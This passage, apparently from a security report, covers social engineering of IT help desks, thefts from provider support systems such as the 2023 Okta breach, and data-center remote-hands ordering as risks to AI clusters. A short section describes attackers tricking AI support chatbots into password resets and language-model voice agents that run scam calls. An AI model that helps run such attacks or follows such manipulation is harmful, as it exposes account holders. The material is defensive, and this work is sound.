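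The registrars' more basic fault was that none of them told the account holder about the attempt. Van Hove and colleagues recommend phoning the number on file, writing to the known email address or posting new login details to the registered address. Any of these would alert the real customer. A data-center landlord could adopt them at little cost, but the researchers did not test landlords or report how many already do so.

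### How quickly training wears off

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested whether training makes employees more resistant to such calls. Four students phoned 48 researchers at a Dutch university and asked each to download and run a program from an untrusted website. One or two weeks earlier, some of the researchers had received a leaflet about telephone scams and a card holder with a printed reminder.

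| Group | People called | Followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Did not receive or recall the leaflet | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| Leaflet one week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Leaflet two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The leaflet seems to have helped employees called one week later, but the groups are so small that each person in the trained groups counts for nine percentage points. The researchers also moved anyone who could not recall the leaflet into the untrained group, which undid part of the random assignment. This should have made training look more effective than it was, since everyone left in the trained groups remembered the leaflet. Even so, trained employees called after two weeks did no better than the untrained group.

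CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's later summary for a British security research center, warns that one round of training is not enough and that just repeating the same message is also ineffective.

The experiment excluded support staff, so it provides no figure for help desks or data-center technicians. Agents take calls from strangers all day, which may make them better at noticing an impostor or more inclined to help. The experiment's download page asked employees for their full employee number, which was on the back of their cards. A real attacker would have collected these numbers, which some desks accept as identification.

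### Cloned voices and automated callers

AI can now imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) raises the possibility that listeners who know a speaker well might do better, but its experiments used voices the participants did not know.

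In a test closer to a scam call, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short clips to 22 people, half read by humans and half by commercial AI voices. The listeners were right 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The low score may have more to do with these recordings than with people in general, since the study used only two human speakers, who read from a script with the "ums" written in. The AI voices did not imitate anyone.

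None of these three studies tested help-desk agents, and for most desks it matters little whether a voice is artificial. An agent serving thousands of employees rarely knows what a particular employee sounds like, and human impostors have done well without cloning voices. Cloning is a greater threat where people rely on recognizing a voice, such as when a manager takes a call from a familiar colleague or a small landlord's technicians know the customer's engineer. It does not make a desk more vulnerable if the desk never accepts a voice as proof of identity.

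Automation could increase the number of attempts, because a criminal group would no longer need to hire a person for every call. In 2024 Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, which connected a language model and synthetic speech to a telephone line. According to Bhatti and colleagues, it extracted sensitive information at substantial rates in controlled tests. They also describe ScamAgent, a later system that retains earlier turns of a conversation and splits a malicious goal into smaller requests.

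### When the support agent is an AI

Companies are also giving AI agents the work of human support staff, sometimes with the same weak checks. *Aegis* (2026), a paper on the security of AI voice agents, includes instructions for a sample IT-support agent that resets a password after the caller gives an email address and the answer to a security question. The agent can also update an employee's phone number, so a later callback to verify a request could reach the attacker instead of the employee.

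The best-documented failure so far was at Meta, where outsiders used an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset passwords on other people's Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the tool sent reset links to email addresses that had never belonged to the accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. The breach began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account, among others.

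The hackers presented this as tricking a chatbot. Meta says the AI tool worked as intended, but a bug kept separate code from comparing the new address with the one on file. Both can be true, since the attackers made their request to the chatbot and the code behind it should have blocked the request. If Meta is right, a model that was harder to trick would not have prevented the breach. Meta turned off the tool, canceled the outstanding links and said it would fix the address check before bringing the tool back.

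The attackers could not log in to accounts with MFA, because the tool reset only the password. A help desk that can also replace the second factor lacks this protection.

Other companies' chatbots have similar faults. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes tests by Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who earned more than $50,000 for reporting flaws in AI customer-service agents. Some agents accepted a forged sender address as evidence that a message came from a real customer. The remedy is to require a logged-in session for any action that affects an account, and to enforce that rule with ordinary software, whatever the AI concludes from the conversation.

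An AI agent does not get tired at the end of a shift as a person does, and it can log every failed check. But a fault in the agent is present in all its conversations at once, which helps explain how one missing comparison at Meta exposed so many accounts in six weeks.

### How repeated calls add up

If each call has a chance p of deceiving the desk and the desk treats every call as new, the chance that at least one of k calls succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5 percent, an attacker who calls ten times has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10). If the desk links the calls and locks the account against further resets after two failures, that chance falls to just under 10 percent (1 − 0.95^2).

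| Assumed chance per call | 2 calls | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These rates are assumptions, because nobody has published measured rates for data-center desks. The formula also treats the calls as independent, so it underestimates the success of a caller who learns from each refusal and overestimates that of a caller who lacks a fact every agent requires.

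Linking calls can greatly reduce the risk without any improvement in the agents' judgment. If each call has a 5 percent chance of success, locking the account after two calls protects against a ten-call attacker about as well as cutting the chance per call to 1 percent. However, the attacker can still try other employees' accounts. With two calls about each of ten employees, or 20 calls in total, the chance of getting into at least one account rises to 64 percent. The desk therefore also needs an alert for an unusual number of failed checks across the company.

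In a separate test, van Hove and colleagues entered 100 wrong login codes at each of the ten registrars. Only two limited wrong codes by account. Three limited them by internet address, so the researchers could continue from a new address, and the other five set no limit. A help desk that tracks suspicious phone numbers but not the accounts callers ask about makes the same mistake as the three registrars that limited codes by address.

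Anyone can trigger a lock by making two calls about an engineer that fail verification, so the lock should block only resets. The engineer's existing login should keep working, and an in-person check should be able to lift the lock.

### What NIST requires for account recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the login rules for federal agencies' online services, and private companies can adopt them. It published the current version of its authentication volume, SP 800-63B-4, in July 2025. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define account recovery as regaining an account after losing control of the passwords or devices needed to log in at the desired level. They recognize four general recovery methods.

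| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The user keeps a random code offline, for example on paper | At least 64 random bits; works once |
| Issued recovery code | The organization sends a code to an address registered earlier | At least six digits; expires after 10 minutes by text or voice, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post (30 days outside the contiguous United States) |
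| Recovery contact | A trusted person chosen in advance receives the code and passes it on | As for issued codes, with up to 24 extra hours |
| Repeated identity proofing | The organization repeats part of its original identity check | The result must match the existing account |

For an account that uses ordinary MFA, which NIST calls authenticator assurance level 2 (AAL2), the user needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a working password or device, or a repeat of the identity check. Issued codes sent by text and by email would not count as different methods. Personal questions, employee numbers and caller ID are not among the four methods.

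AAL3, the highest level, requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy out of its device. Account recovery follows the same rules as AAL2 unless the organization originally checked the person's identity on site to the strictest standard, in which case it must compare the person's face, fingerprint or other biometric with the one recorded at that check. For everyone else, a printed code and a text message can be enough to recover an account that normally requires a security key, so a company protecting model weights could reasonably demand more.

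An organization must also notify the account holder of every recovery. It has to support at least two notification addresses per account and send the notice to all of them except postal ones. At AAL3, it must also send a letter. This is a large improvement on the registrars, which sent no notice, although a letter may arrive days after an intruder has copied what they wanted.

Reporting a lost key is deliberately easier than recovering from the loss. A user who still has one working password or device can report the key missing, and the organization must disable it promptly. An impostor who abuses this rule can cause inconvenience but gains no access.

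NIST allows account recovery through a support agent, but only as an additional method, and the organization must base it on a documented risk analysis. How much this requirement protects accounts depends largely on how honest the analysis is. A company could document that its agents ask for a birth date and an employee number, judge the risk acceptable, and still have a desk that an impostor can fool.

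### Taking resets away from agents

A stricter design removes the agent's power to reset anything. The agent can open a case, explain the process and arrange an appointment, but the identity system registers a new device only after it receives the required codes or approvals directly. A caller therefore cannot talk the agent into a reset. The design also protects agents from blame and threats, and it makes a bribed agent less useful to an attacker.

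The main risk of this design, as the Meta case shows, is that the software may fail to make the check. The company has to test it with requests that should fail, such as a request to send a code to an unregistered address. It also has to keep administrators who can change the rules off the support desk, or a caller will ask for one of them.

Strict rules can lock out real employees. An engineer whose phone and keys are stolen on a trip may be the only person awake who can fix a failing training run, and a desk that cannot help may do the company more harm that night than an impostor would. In Amft and colleagues' test, ten sites refused to restore access to the real owners without the original device or recovery method. Some consumer services accept that outcome. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who loses the password, the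 MFA devices and the backup codes permanently loses the account.

An employer has better options than Reddit because it knows its staff and can meet them in person. It can issue two security keys at the start and ask employees to store them separately, so that they don't lose both at once. Extra keys are expensive for ordinary users, as Amft and colleagues point out, but they cost very little compared with a GPU cluster. The employer can also give each employee a sealed recovery code and name two colleagues as recovery contacts. In less urgent cases, a waiting period gives the real owner time to object. Three of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested waited 3 to 14 days before removing MFA and sent repeated warnings in the meantime.

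Urgent work needs a different arrangement, because nobody can wait three days to fix a failing cluster. The simplest is to have a second on-call engineer who already has access, so the company doesn't need to restore the first engineer's account that night. If it has no second engineer, two managers can approve a temporary login after each has spoken to the first engineer using contact details on file. The login should expire within hours and should not allow the engineer to enroll new devices, export model weights or order physical work at the data center.

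Some employees will still be locked out. Companies can reduce the number by requiring employees to prove, when they enroll, that they have stored the recovery code. Only 6 of the 39 sites that gave Amft and colleagues backup codes tried to check this. A company can also start by ending agent resets only for the accounts whose loss would do the most harm, such as those of administrators and authorized contacts, and let agents keep resetting accounts that give little access.

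## What attackers find in a provider's support system

Removing support agents' ability to perform resets does not protect the files a company has already sent to its suppliers. Provider support staff have to diagnose faults they can't see, so customers send them logs, screenshots and recordings, which usually stay in the support system. The best-documented theft of such files is the 2023 breach of Okta, because Okta and three of its customers each published an account.

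### The Okta breach

When a customer has trouble with Okta's website, support staff often ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of the browser's traffic. The file lets an engineer see what went wrong, but it can also contain the user's session token, because the browser sends the token with each request.

Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traced the breach to a service account (an account meant for software rather than a person) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

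Service accounts generally can't use MFA, because nobody is there to answer the prompt. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quotes the journalist Dan Goodin on other protections Okta could have used, such as limiting the network addresses that could log in and regularly replacing the credentials. An address limit alone might have made the stolen password useless outside Okta's network.

The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and reached files belonging to 134 Okta customers, less than 1 percent of the total. Some were HAR files with working tokens, which the intruder used to hijack sessions at five customers. Three of the five identified themselves: the password manager 1Password, the security company BeyondTrust and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

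A much wider theft took place on the first day, 28 September, when the intruder ran a report listing the name and email address of every user of the support system, according to SecurityWeek's *Okta Broadens Scope of Data Breach* (2023). Only customers on separate systems, such as those for sensitive US government work, were unaffected. Duo reported that Okta did not discover the theft until November, when its staff recreated the intruder's reports and found that one of the stolen files was larger than their own copy.

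The list gave no contact details beyond a name and an email address for 99.6 percent of the users. *Okta reveals additional attackers' activities in October 2023 Breach* (Paganini, 2023) lists the other columns, which were mostly blank but included phone numbers, job roles and the date of the last password change. Even names and email addresses are useful for social engineering here, because many of the users were Okta administrators and a caller who has the list knows that Okta is their supplier.

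### Why Okta missed the downloads

Okta began investigating on 29 September, but for 14 days it found no suspicious downloads. When a user opened a file from a support case, the support system recorded an event tied to that file. If the user opened the same file through the Files tab, as the intruder did, the system recorded a different type of event with a different record number. Okta's investigators started by checking the logs linked to support cases, which did not show the intruder's downloads.

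The same logs misled 1Password. On 29 September, a member of its IT team received an email about a report they had not requested on Okta administrators. The employee had recently uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, over hotel Wi-Fi. 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023) describes how the security team made another HAR file and used its cookies to reproduce the intruder's actions, which proved that such a file was enough for the attack.

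1Password then checked whether someone could have taken the file from Okta. Okta's logs showed that its support engineer had opened the file only after the attack. 1Password downloaded the file from the support case to test whether the logs would have captured an earlier download, and the new download appeared. The test was sensible but covered only the route that the logs recorded correctly. Malware on the employee's laptop became the leading theory, although a scan found none. Okta also suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Further logs from Okta later confirmed the real source, according to *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023).

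BeyondTrust had a stronger clue in the timing. On 2 October, one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file that Okta support had asked for, and within 30 minutes someone was using the administrator's session from an address in Malaysia. The administrator had logged in with a security key, but the stolen session token let the intruder skip that check. BeyondTrust allowed only managed devices to open Okta's administrator console, which kept the intruder out of it.

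The rule did not cover Okta's application programming interface (API), which lets software give Okta instructions directly. BeyondTrust (2023) reports that the intruder used the API to create a new account named like the company's existing service accounts. Monitoring caught this, and BeyondTrust disabled the account before anyone used it. The security key also let investigators rule out a fake login page as the source of the token.

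BeyondTrust told Okta about its concerns the same day and asked on 3 October for the case to go to Okta's security team. Okta's deputy security chief told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company had initially believed the problem did not come from a breach of its own systems. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious IP address. Okta found the service account by searching for that address on 16 October and disabled the account the next day.

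Even then, the logs for the intruder's last few hours were missing. Okta noticed the gap on 18 October, the day someone used a token from a Cloudflare support ticket to enter Cloudflare's Okta system. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) say in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder compromised two employee accounts and that Cloudflare detected this more than 24 hours before hearing from Okta. On 19 October, Okta found more stolen files, revoked the tokens in them and identified Cloudflare as the fifth target.

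The dates suggest that Cloudflare's token was in one of the files missing from the first search, though neither company confirms this. Zaman and colleagues took the attack as a sign that the intruder still had access to the support system on 18 October. Okta's earlier end date is also plausible, because a copied token can keep working after the provider closes the account used to steal it. A provider should revoke every token in every file the intruder could have reached, without waiting for logs to show which files the intruder opened.

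The customers noticed strange activity in their own accounts, but they had no independent way to see who had opened their files at Okta. A support system should therefore log every access under the file's identifier, whichever page the user opens it from. The provider can test this by opening a file in every way the system allows. It should also give customers the access logs for their files when they report a problem.

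### What Okta's fixes would have stopped

Bradbury lists four fixes that Okta had completed by early November 2023. Okta described further changes when it closed its investigation, after an outside forensic firm had found no additional malicious activity. The assessments in the table are judgments based on how the attacks worked.

| Okta's change | What it would have stopped | What it would have left open |
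|---|---|---|
| Disabled the service account | The intruder's access, had Okta done it sooner | Tokens already copied |
| Blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops | The likely leak of the password | Passwords leaked in other ways |
| Added monitoring to the support system | Some of the 19 days of access | Thefts used within minutes |
| Tied administrators' sessions to a network | Use of a stolen token from another network, without a new login | Customers that did not turn the feature on |
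| Required another MFA check for sensitive actions in the administrator console | Possibly the changes to 1Password's login settings | Actions through the API, as at BeyondTrust |
| Changed how long the support system keeps data | Theft of older files | New uploads |

Tying sessions to a network is the most direct defense against the hijackings. The iTnews article *Okta's data breach bigger than first thought* reports that Okta asks for a new login if an administrator's session moves between autonomous systems, which are large groups of internet addresses, each run by a single operator. An intruder who can connect through the same operator as the victim might still avoid this check.

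None of the listed changes removes tokens from the files customers upload. In his first notice about the breach, Bradbury recommended that customers remove the tokens themselves before sharing a HAR file.

### A second intrusion at Cloudflare

Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials exposed in the Okta breach, but it missed those for one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused. In November 2023, an intruder used those credentials to enter the company's internal wiki and ticket system. Cloudflare believes a state was responsible.

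Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that this intruder opened 36 of more than two million tickets, on subjects such as network access, ways around MFA, the replacement of secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder also opened 202 wiki pages and viewed 120 code repositories. An organization's tickets can show an outsider how it controls access and where it makes exceptions.

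The intruder then tried to reach a console server, a machine used to manage other equipment, in a data center in São Paulo that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. The attempt failed, but Cloudflare sent the site's equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection and replaced it even though they found nothing. It also replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, restarted every machine in its global network and deleted all the HAR files on its wiki. Replacing hardware on suspicion alone could cost a GPU cloud far more, so the provider would want to be able to show that an intruder had not altered its servers.

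### Other ways into support systems

Attackers have more often got in through the people who use support tools. In July 2020, callers posed as Twitter's IT department and persuaded employees to enter their passwords on a fake login page, according to a New York regulator's report described by CyberScoop. Some of these employees had no access to the tools for managing customers' accounts. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the attackers used these employees' logins to learn about the company's internal processes, then targeted employees who did have access. The attackers targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45.

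In January 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ took control of a computer used by a support engineer at Sitel, an Okta contractor. Okta received an alert about a suspicious change to the engineer's account on 20 January and suspended the account 70 minutes later (Okta, 2022). But Sitel owned the computer, and Okta did not get the full investigation report until 22 March, hours after Lapsus$ published screenshots.

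Okta first warned that the breach might have affected 366 customers, all those whose accounts Sitel employees had opened over five days. The final investigation found that the intruder had controlled the engineer's computer for 25 minutes and opened two customers' accounts, but had not managed to reset any passwords or MFA (Okta, 2022). Okta's support tool limited what the engineer could do, which probably helped, but because Okta lacked direct information from the computer, hundreds of customers were left in doubt for weeks. By October, Okta had required all outside support staff to use Okta-owned devices (Okta, 2022).

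Mailchimp, which sends email for other companies, had three breaches in less than a year. The Record's *Hacker accessed 319 crypto- and finance-related Mailchimp accounts, company said* reports that in March 2022 an attacker deceived employees, reached an internal support tool, accessed 319 accounts and exported data from 102 of them. Mailchimp (2022) counted another 214 affected accounts that August. In January 2023 an attacker again deceived employees, as well as contractors, and reached 133 accounts through a support tool, according to Mailchimp (2023).

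The August breach also reached customers of the cloud host DigitalOcean, which used Mailchimp to send account emails such as password resets. Attackers tried to reset the passwords of a small number of DigitalOcean customers, and some of the resets succeeded. Healy, writing for DigitalOcean, describes a case in which the attacker reached the second login factor and did not try to complete it. The breach is one of the closest precedents for a GPU cloud, because it put the host's customers at risk through a supplier they may never have heard of.

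Discord, a chat service, disclosed in October 2025 that an intruder had reached its support data through an outside customer-service provider. Discord said the intruder might have seen photographs of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. 5CA, the contractor Discord named, denied that anyone had hacked its own systems. The dispute resembles the one over M&S's service desk, and the public accounts do not show exactly how the intruder got in. The case also shows a drawback of using identity documents to verify callers, since the desk then has to protect the copies.

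In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to reach support cases without deceiving a support agent. The tokens came from Drift, a marketing chat tool owned by Salesloft. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the tokens connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications, and that the thieves used them to copy data from a large number of organizations. Many companies keep their support cases in Salesforce, and customers had pasted passwords and access keys into them.

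Google's researchers found that the thieves searched the stolen data for such secrets. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen cases and replaced them. It told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised. The thieves took the text of Cloudflare's cases but not the attachments, so cleaning HAR files would have made no difference. Okta reported that an attempt to access its Salesforce data failed because the company accepted connections only from approved addresses.

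| Case | Route | Reach | Lesson for a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Calls to employees | 130 accounts targeted | Keep instructions for support tools away from staff who do not use them |
| Okta and Sitel, 2022 | A contractor's computer | Two customers, after a first estimate of up to 366 | Own the devices that contractors use, and limit what their tools can do |
| Mailchimp, 2022–2023 | Deceived staff, in at least two of three breaches | 319, 214 and 133 accounts | Limit how many customers one support login can open |
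| Okta, 2023 | A service account's password | Files of 134 customers, five hijacked sessions and a list of nearly all support users | Restrict service accounts, and remove tokens from uploads |
| Discord, 2025 | An outside support provider | Identity photos of about 70,000 users | Delete identity documents once the check is finished |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens from a connected application | Customer data at hundreds of companies | Scan case text for secrets, and restrict connected applications |

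### Support files from GPU servers

None of these thefts is known to have involved diagnostic files from GPU servers, so the risk to AI clusters has to be inferred from what those files contain. When a GPU fails, its operator usually runs a program that gathers information about the whole machine. NVIDIA's standard bug-report script, for instance, collects system logs and graphics driver details, which can include each GPU's serial number and the names of running programs. Support staff may also ask for the BMC's event log and hardware inventory. If a technician needs to visit the server, the operator adds its location.

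| Detail | Why support may need it | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the server and its parts | To check the warranty and send the right replacement | To identify a real machine in a false request |
| Rack position and cable labels | To find the machine | To describe its location as the customer would |
| Server names and internal addresses | To trace a network fault | To map the cluster and its management network |
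| Names of users, jobs and folders | To match a fault with the work under way | To learn who works on which model |
| Passwords, keys and tokens | Almost never | To log in directly |
| Earlier messages in the case | To see what staff have already tried | To learn about open faults and the names of authorized contacts |

The credentials are the most urgent problem, but the customer can replace them after a breach. Serial numbers and rack positions are harder to change, so they stay useful to an attacker for as long as the server is in place. An attacker could also mention a real fault on a real machine, so that a false request fits what the provider's staff already expect. Details of an open case are especially valuable because the staff may be waiting for the customer to reply.

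A provider is vulnerable if it treats details such as serial numbers as proof of identity. A serial number identifies the machine a request concerns, but the manufacturer, the landlord, the cloud provider and anyone who has read the support case may all know it. Even when the details in a request are accurate, the provider should confirm the requester's identity and authority over a known channel.

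### Removing secrets before and after upload

The simplest way to protect a HAR file is to log out as soon as the recording is finished, before uploading it. If logging out cancels the token on the server, anyone who later steals the file gets a token that no longer works. Some websites only delete the browser's copy, so the token in the file still works. Logging out also doesn't remove any passwords, API keys or personal data from the file.

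Customers can remove those with a cleaning tool such as HAR Sanitizer, which Cloudflare released for free after the Okta breach. For some kinds of token, a tool can remove just the cryptographic signature and leave the rest, so the engineer can still read the token's contents but nobody can use it to log in.

Customers often skip this step. Okta's instructions already warned customers about sensitive data, but they did not appear to follow the warning consistently, according to *Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach* (Sanabria, 2024). Sanabria recommends that providers also clean the files when they arrive. The provider should do this before staff or connected applications can open the file, and should discard the original. It can scan the text of messages in the same way, which would have reduced the harm from the Salesloft thefts.

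Automatic cleaning works best on secrets with a recognizable format. It can easily miss a password in an ordinary sentence or a key in a screenshot. It can also remove the evidence an engineer needs, particularly when the fault involves logging in. In that case, the customer could reproduce the fault with a temporary account that has no access to anything important.

Server logs need different treatment because the names in them are often useful. The open-source diagnostic tool sos, common on Linux servers, can replace server names and addresses with consistent substitutes, and the customer keeps the key linking them to the originals. An engineer can still see that the same machine appears in two logs without learning its real name. Serial numbers are harder to hide when the customer wants a part replaced, but a question about software usually doesn't require them.

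### Deleting files sooner

If a provider deletes files after D days, an intruder who has access for T days can read roughly D + T days of uploads. In a 20-day intrusion, about as long as Okta's, the intruder could read 385 days of uploads if the provider keeps files for a year, but only 27 if it keeps them for a week. This assumes that the intruder can open every file and that the provider also deletes copies in email, chat and connected applications.

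Short retention helps most with information that stays useful to attackers for a long time, such as network names and forgotten API keys. It would not have protected BeyondTrust, whose token the intruder used within half an hour. However, an intermittent GPU fault may take weeks to diagnose, and manufacturers may need old logs to recognize a pattern. A provider can keep the error codes and delete the rest of the file when the case closes.

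### Tying tokens to a network or device

Tying a token to a network makes it less useful to someone who copies it elsewhere, but can interrupt legitimate users who travel or switch between office and mobile connections. A looser restriction causes fewer interruptions but lets an intruder use the token from more addresses.

Tying the session to a device protects it better. A private key stays on the device, which must regularly prove that it still has the key. A HAR file may record one of these proofs, but not the key needed to make the next one. An intruder who controls the device can still use the session, and the protection covers only services that check for the key.

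BeyondTrust's experience shows that APIs need as much attention as the login page. An AI developer may strictly control logins to its cloud provider's website, yet let a script with a permanent key start, stop or erase servers from anywhere. The developer should make such keys expire and limit each one to known IP addresses and the tasks its script performs.

### Asking the customer before staff look

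Some providers let customers decide whether support staff may see their data. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs access to a customer's data submits a request explaining why, and someone the customer has designated approves or rejects it. In the Azure version, an unanswered request expires after four days, and approved access lasts for a limited time. Google Cloud offers a similar product, Access Approval, along with logs of what its staff accessed.

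This kind of approval could have limited several of the breaches in which attackers reached customers' accounts through support tools. At Sitel, for example, the intruder would have needed each customer's consent before opening its account, and an unexpected request would have alerted the customer. Approval is effective only if the software enforces the customer's decision, so that nobody using a support engineer's login can bypass it.

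Customer approval would have done much less in the 2023 Okta breach. Customer Lockbox and Access Approval protect data in the customer's cloud environment, but not the copies of files that a customer uploads to a support case. A support system could ask for approval each time someone opens an attachment, but the requests would be so frequent that customers might start approving them automatically. It would make more sense to encrypt the most sensitive files so that only the engineers assigned to the case can open them, and to notify the customer when anyone else tries.

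Both products also have exceptions. Microsoft's engineers can bypass Customer Lockbox in emergencies such as a major outage, and it does not apply to legal demands for data. An intruder who has taken over the account of the customer's approver can also approve requests. A customer who requires approval for everything needs an approver available at night, or a failed training run may wait until morning for the provider's engineer to look at it.

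Before renting GPU servers, an AI developer should ask which of the provider's staff can see its data without approval, and whether the same rules cover access through the baseboard management controller (BMC). An administrator using the BMC may be able to restart a server or load different software without going through the customer consent system.

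## How a remote-hands request is authorized and carried out

Physical work on a server starts when a customer orders it from the company that runs the building. This process is separate from customer approval systems such as Customer Lockbox, which govern what a provider's staff do over a network. Several companies that run such buildings publish customer instructions detailed enough to trace an ordinary request from order to closure, though a busy site may not always follow them.

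### Who may place an order

A landlord contracts with a company, which usually appoints administrators to decide which of its employees can order work. Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, sells remote hands as Smart Hands. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* says users need a specific permission to order the service through the customer portal, the website where customers manage their space.

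Iron Mountain, a records-storage company that also runs data centers, divides this authority into roles. Five of those in Iron Mountain's *How it Works* bear on physical work:

| Role | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Administrator | Add and remove people, approve work orders, and order remote hands and cross-connects (cables to another company's equipment) |
| Access Administrator | Approve physical access, by email or portal ticket |
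| Smart Hands | Submit tickets for billable remote-hands work |
| Cross-connect Admin | Order cross-connects |
| Reporting | See all of the company's tickets |

An engineer who only needs servers restarted can hold the Smart Hands role, which does not allow them to let anyone into the building. Administrators can request restarts and authorize entry, so their accounts need the most protection. Iron Mountain customers who need a new portal password call or email its operations center, or have their own administrator request one. The reliability of the roles therefore depends on how well the center identifies callers.

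Global Switch, a landlord in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, has a simpler scheme of administrators, users who can request services and users who can only view them. Its *Customer Services Handbook* (2024), written for the Amsterdam site, also limits requests to direct customers. An AI developer that rents servers from a GPU cloud would therefore have to ask the cloud's staff to place the order. The landlord can check that the cloud's employee is allowed to order work, but it cannot tell whether the developer asked for it.

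### How the order reaches a technician

On the Equinix portal, the customer chooses a type of work from a catalog, then the data center, the cage (a fenced enclosure around one customer's racks) and, if needed, the cabinet. The customer describes the work and can attach up to five files, which Equinix sends to the technicians on site. The order also needs a technical contact to answer the technician's questions and a notification contact to receive progress emails. One person can be both, and the customer can add contacts who have no portal account.

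The customer can ask the technician to phone the main technical contact before starting or after finishing. The call helps the technician and the contact coordinate, but it is not out-of-band confirmation, because whoever places the order also chooses who receives the call.

Companies with many servers can have software place the orders. *RemoteHandsTickets-v1 1.0.0*, the programming interface manual from Digital Realty, another large landlord, describes how a program obtains a temporary token and sends it with each ticket. Only four fields are required: a title, the site, whether the work is planned or urgent, and its category. The exact location and detailed instructions are optional, though the instructions can run to many pages. The sender can also list email addresses to receive notices.

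Equinix offers a similar interface, which programs access with a client ID and a secret. MFA can't protect the secret, just as it couldn't protect the service account in the Okta breach.

Staff still take some orders directly. Equinix's *Did you know?* tells customers that they no longer need to contact an account manager or the service desk for Smart Hands, but Equinix's *Order Types* lists a few jobs that still go through one of the two, such as moving a cabinet with the equipment inside it. At Global Switch, a customer with an emergency submits the request through the portal and also phones to confirm it arrived.

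A Global Switch ticket includes a reference number, the company's name, a contact's details, the suite, the cabinet, the equipment and the actions required. None of these fields covers what the machine is running or why the customer wants the work done. The technician works under the customer's direction.

When the work is finished, Global Switch emails the customer and updates the ticket. Equinix emails notification contacts about the order's status, but technical contacts receive no booking or completion notices. The customer can reopen a completed order and receives a survey about the service. "Completed" means the technician considers the ticket done, so a customer who needs to know the server's condition still has to check it through photographs, the server's logs or attestation.

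A customer who notices a false order has to act before the technician carries it out. Digital Realty's customers can request cancellation of a ticket that is new or in progress, but the system only replies that staff will be in touch, so it would be sensible to phone the site as well.

### What customers can order

Equinix, Digital Realty and Global Switch offer many of the same remote-hands services. The table groups these by what the technician touches. The effects on GPU servers in the last column are inferred, since none of the three providers describes them.

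| What the work touches | Examples | Possible effect on GPU servers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Restarting a machine, or switching a circuit on or off | Stops the jobs on one server, or on everything the circuit feeds |
| Cables | Installing, moving, removing or testing connections | Cuts a server off, or changes which networks it can reach |
| Parts and whole machines | Installing, replacing or removing equipment, or swapping storage media | Changes the hardware, or separates stored data from its server |
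| Shipments and disposal | Receiving packages, packing and sending equipment, or arranging its destruction | Brings hardware into the building or takes it out |
| Photographs and records | Pictures of the cage, equipment inventories, entry logs, or lists of people with active access cards | Changes nothing, but shows what is there and who can reach it |
| Console | Helping with a keyboard and screen, typing commands, or connecting a laptop | Lets someone elsewhere work as if standing at the machine |

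At Equinix, a standard order to install, move or remove equipment covers up to 100 rack units, and a large order up to 500. A rack unit is a slot about 4.4 centimeters high, and a server with eight GPUs often takes up eight of them, so the limits are about 12 and 62 such servers. That is a small part of a frontier training cluster, but model weights fit on far less equipment than training needs, so removing one storage server that holds them could matter more than removing a dozen GPU servers.

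Colocation providers also sort work by urgency. Digital Realty treats restarts, keyboard-and-screen help and equipment replacement as urgent, and installation, removal, cabling and audits as planned work. Equinix customers report service interruptions through a separate trouble ticket. This sorting is reasonable because a failed server costs money every minute, but it leaves the least time to check requests for restarts and keyboard-and-screen help.

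Some landlords add a check when equipment leaves the site. Global Switch requires a separate removal request from an authorized person for anything over 5 kilograms, and its guards may compare the items with the request. This gives someone other than the technician a chance to notice that a server is being removed, but storage drives are light enough to fall below the limit.

### A live console session

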